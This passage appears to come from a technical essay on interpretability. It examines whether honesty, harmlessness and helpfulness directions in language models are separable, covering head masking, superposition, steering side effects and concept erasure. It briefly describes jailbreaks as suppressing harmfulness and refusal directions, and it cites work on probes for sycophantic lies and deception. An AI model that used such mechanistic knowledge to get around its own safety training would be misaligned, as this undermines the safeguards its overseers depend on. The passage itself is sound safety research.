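To test whether the heads matter for behavior, Ma and colleagues masked them by multiplying their contribution by 0.001, and had a language model judge the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the honesty heads reduced honest answers from 61 to 14 per cent, while masking the same number of random heads reduced them to 41 per cent. Helpful answers fell from 85 to 34 per cent (77 with random heads), and safe answers to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench fell from 44 to 20 per cent (35 with random heads).

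Because the three values share heads, masking the heads for one also affected the other two. In Llama 3.1 8B, each pair of values shares between 86 and 95 heads, compared with about 23 expected by chance. The overlap is nearly the same for the pair whose directions are 64 degrees apart as for the pair whose directions are 94 degrees apart.

The heads are clearly important for these values, but less clearly specific to them. Ma and colleagues argue for specificity because masking the value heads left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, at 10.14 on one corpus. But perplexity also stayed at 10.14 when they masked random heads, even though this lowered honesty by 20 points, so the unchanged perplexity is weak evidence of specificity.

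### A theorem that assumes small cross-effects

Ma and colleagues also steer several values at once, adding a weighted mix of their directions. Their theorem says that, for small interventions, the score for value j changes by approximately

α_j c_j + Σ_{k≠j} α_k ε_jk

where α_k is the weight on value k, c_j is the effect of value j's own intervention, and ε_jk is the effect of value k's intervention on value j. If the cross-effects ε_jk are much smaller than c_j, the first term dominates and every value with a positive weight improves. The proof takes this smallness from an assumption of weak coupling, so it can't be used to show that cross-effects are small.

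The assumption also fits the paper's own data poorly. It requires two values to share few heads compared with the number each has, but in Llama 3.1 8B every pair shares more than half. It also requires that the gradients of the two values do not strongly oppose each other in shared heads, which the measured angles do not establish.

In Qwen3-4B, steering toward all six values studied (the other three were complexity, verbosity and coherence) improved every one on two datasets. In Qwen3-8B, however, harmlessness fell by 4 to 10 points on both datasets at all three steering strengths. Each dataset had only 200 questions, so a single 4-point drop could be noise, but six drops out of six are harder to dismiss, even if the three strengths were tested on the same questions. The angles between the honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness directions are similar in the two models, so no one could have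 predicted from them which model would lose harmlessness.

### Truth, lying and honesty

TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, which is only part of honesty as Askell and colleagues define it. A model that repeats a misconception from its training data gives a false answer without lying.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how much this distinction matters inside a model. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To collect these, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

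They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on the other kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A direction from TruthfulQA could also miss sycophantic lies. The engineer could then find it orthogonal to harmlessness without learning how harmlessness relates to flattering a user with a wrong answer.

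A probe trained to detect truth on all the domains together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction does exist. But steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along domain-specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones.

Geometry was still useful for predicting which probes would transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues then weighted the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

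cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The weighted version explained 98 per cent. Activations vary mostly within fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and the weighting discounts the rest, where differences between probes hardly affect classification. This is good evidence that the weighted angle predicts detection, but it does not measure how steering one behavior affects another.

Some researchers label the instruction instead of the statement. They give the model the same facts after telling it to be honest or dishonest, and take the difference in its activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that their names did not always match their training data. Several "deception" probes were in effect lie detectors. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank a model's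 actual lies in a game. A direction labeled "honesty" may therefore track true statements, honest instructions or the absence of lying, and each could have a different angle with the harmlessness direction.

### Preferences as labels for harmlessness and helpfulness

The labels for harmlessness are relative. A crowdworker who compared two harmful responses still had to prefer one, and the probe then learned that response as an example of harmlessness. Ma and colleagues scored the model's behavior by a different standard, counting an answer as safe if it avoided responding to a harmful request, so their harmlessness score largely measures refusal. The judge's harmlessness scores were at least consistent with a human annotator's. On 50 answers, their agreement was 0.875 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for honesty.

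Evidence from reward models, which score responses and supply the training signal for chatbots, suggests that harmlessness and helpfulness conflict internally. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both, and identified the neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were common to the two values, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance.

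Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved it on helpfulness tasks. In the models trained on both values, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off neurons specific to one value lowered it by at most 1.2. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-value models into the mixed ones. Activations from the two single-value models tended to move the score in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but this pattern was very weak on helpfulness tasks.

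These results come from neurons in small reward models, while Ma found partly aligned directions in the attention heads of chatbots, so the results do not contradict Ma's. They do show that a positive cosine in one experiment is weak evidence that the two values support each other.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Harmlessness also combines two steps, detecting that a request is harmful and declining it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent these at different positions in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, even when the model complies. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, cluster by whether the model will refuse.

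Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from one position and a refusal direction from the other. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

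In the comments on a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "refusal" in this test means answering "No", not declining to answer. The researchers agreed and said that the refusal direction seems to work by directly eliciting refusal tokens. This weakens half of the test, because a vector that promotes words like "No" would produce that answer whatever the model represented about harm. The change from "No" to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because promoting refusal words would not cause it.

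Later work measured the angle in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies refusal, and found cosines of at most 0.10 at every layer.

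Steering harmfulness in Zhao's models produces refusals, although the engineer would call the harmfulness and refusal directions independent. A safe model should work this way, detecting harm first and refusing because of it. Two directions can be nearly orthogonal and still belong to successive steps of one computation. However, the evidence for this comes from different models, and in the multilingual one, a harm vector added at layer 10 in a single pass faded before reaching the output.

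*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions more strongly, because jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) work by suppressing them.

Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through training and found that the directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one.

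### Two harm directions in the same layer

The position where a researcher reads the activations can matter even with the same texts, layer and model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted harm directions from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in two ways. The first used the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, which is the standard method for finding a refusal direction. The second took the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens.

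In four small chat models, the maximum-based and last-token directions were on average 73 degrees apart. Both detected harm almost perfectly, with a mean AUROC of 0.99. Each also detected harm in activations extracted with the other's method, with a mean AUROC of 0.98 for the maximum-based direction and 0.94 for the last-token direction.

The two directions are 73 degrees apart, which Llorente-Saguer calls near-orthogonal. The term overstates their separation, because in spaces of this size 73 degrees is many standard deviations from the angle expected by chance, so the directions do have something in common. But removing the last-token direction and refitting changed detection from the maximum-based activations by at most 0.02, while it cut detection at the last token by 0.19 to 0.40.

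Two orthogonal directions can detect the same thing. If harmful prompts raise the first two entries of an activation together, either entry alone will detect harm, even though the two axes are at right angles. A worse problem for the engineer is that an honesty direction can be orthogonal to one harm direction but not to another. If honesty is at exactly 90 degrees to one harm direction, and a second harm direction is 73 degrees from the first, the angle between honesty and the second can be anything from 17 to 163 degrees.

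High accuracy is not enough to choose a harm direction, and it may not even show that a probe detects harm. In the raw data, every harmful prompt in the fitting set ended with a full stop and almost no benign one did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting. The maximum-based direction has a further limitation for steering because each entry can come from a different token, so the combined vector may not resemble any activation the model computes.

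The study leaves open whether the two directions reflect one feature or two. One may be closer to refusal and the other to recognition, as in Zhao's work. In versions of the models from which others had removed the refusal direction, the AUROC for detecting harm from the maximum-based activations stayed within 0.003 of its original value, which is consistent with the two being separate.

Format can have a similar effect outside safety. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Pan and colleagues' probe and contrast directions for the same values were also nearly orthogonal.

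### Effective steering without the concept's features

Directions can also be chosen by their effect on behavior instead of by detection, which might solve the problem. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether vectors that steer a concept match the model's representation of it. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the features for that concept should stand out when the autoencoder breaks the vector down.

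Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the top 20 features for a steering vector included the concept's own features at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance for any combination of method and layer. Vectors from analytical methods aligned mainly with features for formatting and syntax. Gradient training, which adjusts a vector directly until the output changes as desired, produced the vectors with the largest effects on behavior, and these were nearly orthogonal to the concept's own features.

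Near-orthogonality is normally unremarkable in a space with so many dimensions, but here the steering vectors were predicted to match the autoencoder's features, so the mismatch is informative. Its implications for the model are less certain, because the steering vectors may change behavior without using the concept's usual representation, or the autoencoder's features may not capture that representation well. The concepts came from a general benchmark and a security benchmark, so the result may not apply to honesty or harmlessness.

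*Steerable but Not Decodable* makes the first possibility more plausible. Some of its function vectors steered tasks with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet produced incoherent lists of words when the researchers translated them directly into next-token predictions. More flexible decoders recovered some of the information, but no method the researchers tried could read five of the cases. An engineer who steers with such vectors would need to measure the angles between the vectors themselves, because the angles between features or probes with the same names could be quite different.

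## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d directions that are all orthogonal to one another. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the model probably represents far more than 4,096 features, including people, places, grammatical forms and topics as well as values. If each feature has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The directions for honesty and harmlessness could be orthogonal to each other while both overlap with those of many other features that are active at the same time.

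If the cosine between any two directions only has to stay below some small limit, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate or remove a little interference between them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

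h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The Gram matrix WᵀW contains the inner products between all pairs of these directions, so it determines how much each active feature shows up in the readouts of the others. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset for each feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

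With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon works because of ReLU. The table shows what each readout would be before ReLU, for directions of length one and no offset.

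| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes both negative readings, and a negative offset can reduce or remove the two readings of 0.31. The offset also lowers the correct reading, but slightly longer vectors compensate for this. Without ReLU, negative overlaps also cause errors, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

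When features 1 and 3 are both active, the filter fails, and the absent feature 2 gets a reading three times as high as either of them. Training still produces this arrangement because the failure is rare. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in only 8 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each feature were active half the time.

Steering may disrupt this arrangement. It can keep one feature active at every token, even alongside features it rarely appeared with in training. Because those combinations were rare, training put little pressure on the network to learn to filter them.

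### Right angles between features that occur together

In larger toy networks, 400 features in 30 dimensions formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Each group had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, so features interfered within a group but not across groups. Two features from different groups are at exactly 90 degrees, but each can still receive interference from other features in its own group.

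How features occur in the data affects which ones become orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set were always active together. The network represented the features within each set in nearly orthogonal directions. In smaller networks, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which causes no interference when ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero.

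Jiang and colleagues' theory linked right angles to independent concepts, but in these networks, the features that depended on each other most were the ones at right angles. Honest and harmless tones may well occur together in a chatbot's training data, and a right angle between their representations could reflect that. The result also partly supports the engineer, because training put right angles where interference would have done the most damage.

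When the network had too few dimensions to keep features at right angles, features that occurred together pointed in similar directions, and with even fewer dimensions they merged into one. If two values merged this way, a researcher looking for them would find one direction for both.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of the toy model. They also said it was very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

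### A hundred small overlaps

How much interference should we expect in a space the size of a language model's? Suppose a feature has strength a along the unit vector r, and k other features are active with strength 1 along unit vectors u₁ to u_k. The reading along r is

rᵀh = a + rᵀu₁ + rᵀu₂ + … + rᵀu_k

If the directions are random, each cosine averages zero and has variance 1/d. The variances of independent terms add up, so the total interference has variance k/d and a typical size of

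√(k/d)

With 100 other features in 4,096 dimensions, each overlap is typically 0.016, but together they come to 10/64, or about 0.16 of a feature at full strength. This assumes that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If all 100 had the same sign, they would add up to 1.6, more than the feature itself.

The number k counts only active features. With 20 active, the interference falls to 0.07, even if the model has stored a million features. Whether small overlaps matter therefore depends on sparsity, which a table of pairwise cosines does not measure.

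Adding αv changes the reading along r by α(rᵀv) whatever other features are active. If behavior depended linearly on the reading, those features would not affect the cross-effect of steering, but they can if the dependence is nonlinear. Suppose a later layer does not respond to harmlessness readings below 0.3. A background reading of 0.16 has no effect alone, and neither does steering honesty by 10 units at a cosine of 0.016, which also adds 0.16. Together they reach 0.32, which is above the threshold. The same steering vector, at the same angle, would then change harmlessness in some contexts and not in others.

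Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behavior on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly. The engineer's claim about honesty and harmlessness is about the model more broadly.

### Training a model to have more orthogonal features

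If overlap causes side effects, reducing it should make interventions cleaner. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) offers a theorem and an experiment in support of this view, and is probably the best case for it.

In the theorem, n features have strengths z and unit directions f₁ to f_n, and G is the Gram matrix of those directions. Reading each feature with its own direction gives Gz instead of z. The ideal output depends on Az, for some matrix A, and the actual output depends on AGz. Now raise one feature by δ and compare the ideal distribution over outputs with the actual one. If k features are active at random, with mean zero and variance σ², then the squared difference, averaged over which feature is raised, is at most

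½‖A‖² (n − 1) μ (kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the mean squared cosine between different features and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The kσ² part comes from features that were already active, as in the previous calculation, and the δ² part comes from the intervention. Both shrink as the features become more orthogonal. This is only an upper limit, and in a small simulation it was not tight, but the actual mismatch did fall when the features overlapped less.

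When n unit vectors share d dimensions, (n − 1)μ must also be at least n/d − 1, which is known as the Welch bound. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the minimum is 27.4, and random directions would give 28.4. With that many features, even the best arrangement would have only slightly less overlap than a random one, so a penalty on overlap can help mainly by removing the extra alignment that features acquire in training.

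They trained sparse autoencoders with such a penalty at four strengths, including zero. They inserted each one after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it with only 20 features active at a time, and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on mathematics problems. Then they swapped the features that represent men's first names with one another. In a problem about Jason, for example, they switched off the "Jason" feature wherever it was active and switched on the "Mike" feature instead. With 12 names and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 cases.

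The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of answers without the penalty and 74.9 per cent with the strictest one. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case, replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums made the model write about Aquaman, but it still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. The main result also held in Llama 3.2 1B, where the stricter penalties removed the old name more reliably as well.

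The name rate measures only whether the intended change happened. To check for other changes, Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer remained after the swap, from 0 to 1. This score rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strictest penalty, and the two weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. In a smaller test with animals instead of names, it rose from 0.761 to 0.819, but with locations it stayed about the same. The evidence that orthogonality strengthens the intended effect is therefore better than the evidence that it reduces side effects.

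With the strictest penalty, the model also used only about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from storing fewer features, which lowers the floor, rather than from arranging them better.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that names are an easy case, because a letter writer's name has no bearing on the number of pages. An answer's honesty, however, can easily affect whether it is harmful. Miller and colleagues also built orthogonality into a model and retrained the model around it, whereas the engineer found orthogonality in an existing model.

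### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can be steered separately. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They could then control how strongly two concepts were correlated, for instance by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

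The concepts were well separated by the usual measures. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and it generally took about ten features to recover a concept fully. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change the others.

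For each concept, they set the feature most correlated with it to five times its highest normal value, then used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. A feature's *selectivity* is its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of autoencoder, at low and high correlation between the two linked concepts.

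| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine values of the other concepts (past tense, negative sentiment and so on). A typical side effect was roughly between a seventh and a half of the intended effect, which is still far from zero. Correlation in the training data does not seem to be the cause, since selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

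The steered features may have been the wrong ones, because a feature that detects a concept in the input doesn't necessarily control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues tested this by choosing features based on their estimated effect on the output. Steering then had larger effects but was slightly less selective.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether pairs of features interact by steering both at once. The sum of the features' separate effects predicted their joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. They call such features disjoint, and conclude that evidence that two features work in separate spaces does not establish that each affects only one concept.

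The conclusion is right, but the test does not show that the features occupy separate spaces. If a score depends linearly on the activations, the effects of any two vectors add up, even if the vectors are parallel, so the experiment provides little evidence about angles. It does make it unlikely that the side effects came from interactions between the steered features. They more likely came from the effect each feature has by itself.

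Miller's theorem does not rule out such effects. It limits the gap between the actual output and the ideal output, but the ideal output can itself include spillover. Suppose honesty and harmlessness have strengths z₁ and z₂ in orthogonal directions, and the model's harmlessness score is z₂ − 0.5z₁ because franker answers reveal more dangerous facts. Raising z₁ by 2 lowers the harmlessness score by 1, even though the mismatch in the theorem is zero and steering both values at once gives exactly the sum of the separate effects. The spillover comes from the matrix A, which determines how each feature affects the output, and making the features more orthogonal would not change A.

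The two experiments' results may be compatible because reducing overlap between features can remove interference, as Miller and colleagues found to some extent, but cannot remove a feature's own effect on a second behavior. Neither experiment involved values like honesty, and Mueller's sentences were much simpler than a chatbot's answers.

### Neurons as features

Superposition became popular partly because it could explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a block that expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and writes the result back. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match single features, which we'd expect if features outnumber neurons.

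*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this. It found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and it built on this result with a method that uses neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a model behind a particular behavior.

The result weakens the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but it is compatible with some superposition. A neuron could represent one feature when positive and another when negative, so that the two share one dimension like the opposite pairs in the toy model. And if features are sparse, two unrelated features that share a neuron would seldom be active together.

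Neurons are also orthogonal by construction, since each is its own axis in the expanded list, but the block does not preserve all those right angles when it writes its result back to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons and the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write there cannot all be orthogonal, even if each neuron has a clear function. Researchers usually measure the angle between honesty and harmlessness in the residual stream or in attention heads, and the sparsity of neurons does not change what that angle means.

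Neurons could still give the engineer better units to intervene on. If enough of them are understandable, the engineer could list the neurons that contribute to honest answers and check which also contribute to harmless ones. Some neurons would probably contribute to both. For example, a neuron that detects only requests for medical advice could make answers more candid about uncertainty and also more cautious, so switching it off would change both values.

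## Erasing one concept and keeping the others

Instead of switching off neurons, the engineer could try to remove one value completely and check whether the other remains. *Concept erasure* transforms activations so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict a concept from them. It has to remove everything those predictors could use, whereas directional ablation removes only what lies along one direction. Erasure is therefore the strictest test, for linear predictors, of whether two concepts are separate.

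Most of the evidence concerns gender, race or part of speech, not values. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses three standard benchmarks. In each, the concept to erase is gender or race, and the information to keep is a profession, a sentiment or whether a tweet mentions another user. Honesty is probably a harder case, since it is harder to label.

### Removing one classifier after another

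*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors orthogonal to its weights. That classifier can no longer predict the concept, but a new one trained on the projected activations often can, so INLP repeats the two steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

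They tested the method on word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. They also proved that each classifier in the sequence is orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, which means that many orthogonal directions carried information about the same concept.

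Each round of INLP also removes whatever else the activations stored along the direction it erases. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

### The smallest edit that hides a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out what such a projection must do. Activations x *linearly guard* a concept z if no linear predictor can predict z from x better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function. They prove that this holds exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept:

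Cov(x, z) = 0

For a yes-or-no concept, this means that the average activation is the same whether the concept is present or absent. A linear predictor's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation equaled the average for its class. If the averages are the same, the predictor can't do better than one that ignores the activations.

Many transformations meet this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

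r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data, so that it varies equally in every direction. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_xz, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations and the concept, so P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

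The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually not in the original one. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same formula gives the smallest change under every inner product, so a researcher can erase a concept without choosing an inner product, although measuring an angle requires choosing one.

On a dataset of short biographies, they erased gender from the embeddings of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. A classifier's accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

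### Orthogonal axes with correlated concepts

Suppose an activation has two entries, (z, w), one for each concept. The axes are at right angles, and each entry has mean 0 and variance 1. Across the data, the two entries have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the same responses tend to show both concepts.

Deleting the z axis leaves (0, w). Anyone who can read w can still use it to predict z, with a correlation of 0.6.

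To erase z fully, LEACE needs the covariance between the activation and z, which is (1, 0.6). The formula then simplifies to

r(z, w) = (z, w) − z(1, 0.6) = (0, w − 0.6z)

The remaining entry's covariance with z is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so linear predictors can't use it to predict z. Its covariance with w is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and its standard deviation is √0.64 = 0.8, so its correlation with w is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8.

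| | Activation | Best linear correlation with z | Best linear correlation with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (z, w) | 1 | 1 |
| z axis deleted | (0, w) | 0.6 | 1 |
| z erased | (0, w − 0.6z) | 0 | 0.8 |

No other linear method can do better, because w − 0.6z and its multiples are the only linear combinations of the two entries that are uncorrelated with z. Orthogonal axes therefore do not make the information separable. If w and z have a correlation of ρ, deleting z's axis leaves a linear readout that correlates with z at ρ. Erasing all linear information about z leaves a readout that correlates with w at √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.995 when ρ = 0.1 and 0.44 when ρ = 0.9.

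Erasure depends on the angle between the concepts' directions after whitening. In this example, the cosine of that angle equals the correlation, so the whitened directions are 53 degrees apart even though the original axes are at 90. This cosine is the same quantity as Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted cosine, which predicted how well truth probes transfer. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) make the general point that LEACE leaves the covariance with a second concept intact only if that concept and the erased one are orthogonal after whitening.

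None of this refutes the engineer's claim about steering at a single layer, but the claim doesn't extend to removing a concept. If the engineer deletes the honesty axis, later layers can still partly recover honesty from harmlessness. Erasing honesty fully changes the result for any later layer that reads harmlessness from the second entry. For the activation (2, 1), that entry changes from 1 to −0.2.

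### Traces that survive, and layers that rebuild them

Linear guardedness does not limit what nonlinear predictors can recover. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3 per cent in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar gap with LEACE. They erased facial attributes from the embeddings of four image models and tried to recover them on new images. Linear classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot find.

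They can also make the concept readable by a linear probe again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of objects' spatial extent from one layer. After the next attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9 per cent of the variation in that measure, compared with 91.2 per cent without erasure. The results do not establish whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

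*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) erased the speaker's gender at the input of each layer of a speech recognition model. Most layers recovered it by their output, but the last two could not. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed part of speech from individual layers of BERT, and it was similarly easy to recover when removed from one of the first seven. Probes on later layers then lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 when the removal came later in the network.

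Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model clearly relied on the erased information. An older eraser that also guarantees linear guardedness raised the loss to 3.24. Much of that extra damage probably came from losing other features, so an engineer who used only the older eraser would overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

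### Readable information that the model does not use

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can detect. They removed each property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using the property.

Any large edit could lower accuracy, so as a control the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the output layer. If this restored accuracy, losing the property was enough to explain the drop.

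BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent, because the model could see the words it was predicting. The other accuracies, also in per cent, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
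| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases far better than guessing, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the removal mattered. The result for phrases depends on the task, though. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so the model may make slight use of that information there.

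The results for grammatical dependency are much harder to interpret. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy to only 74 per cent, so INLP must have removed other useful features.

Belrose and colleagues later repeated the part-of-speech experiment at each layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only a mild effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. The layer at which a model seems to use a concept can therefore depend on the method used to remove it.

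### Probes that remove the wrong features

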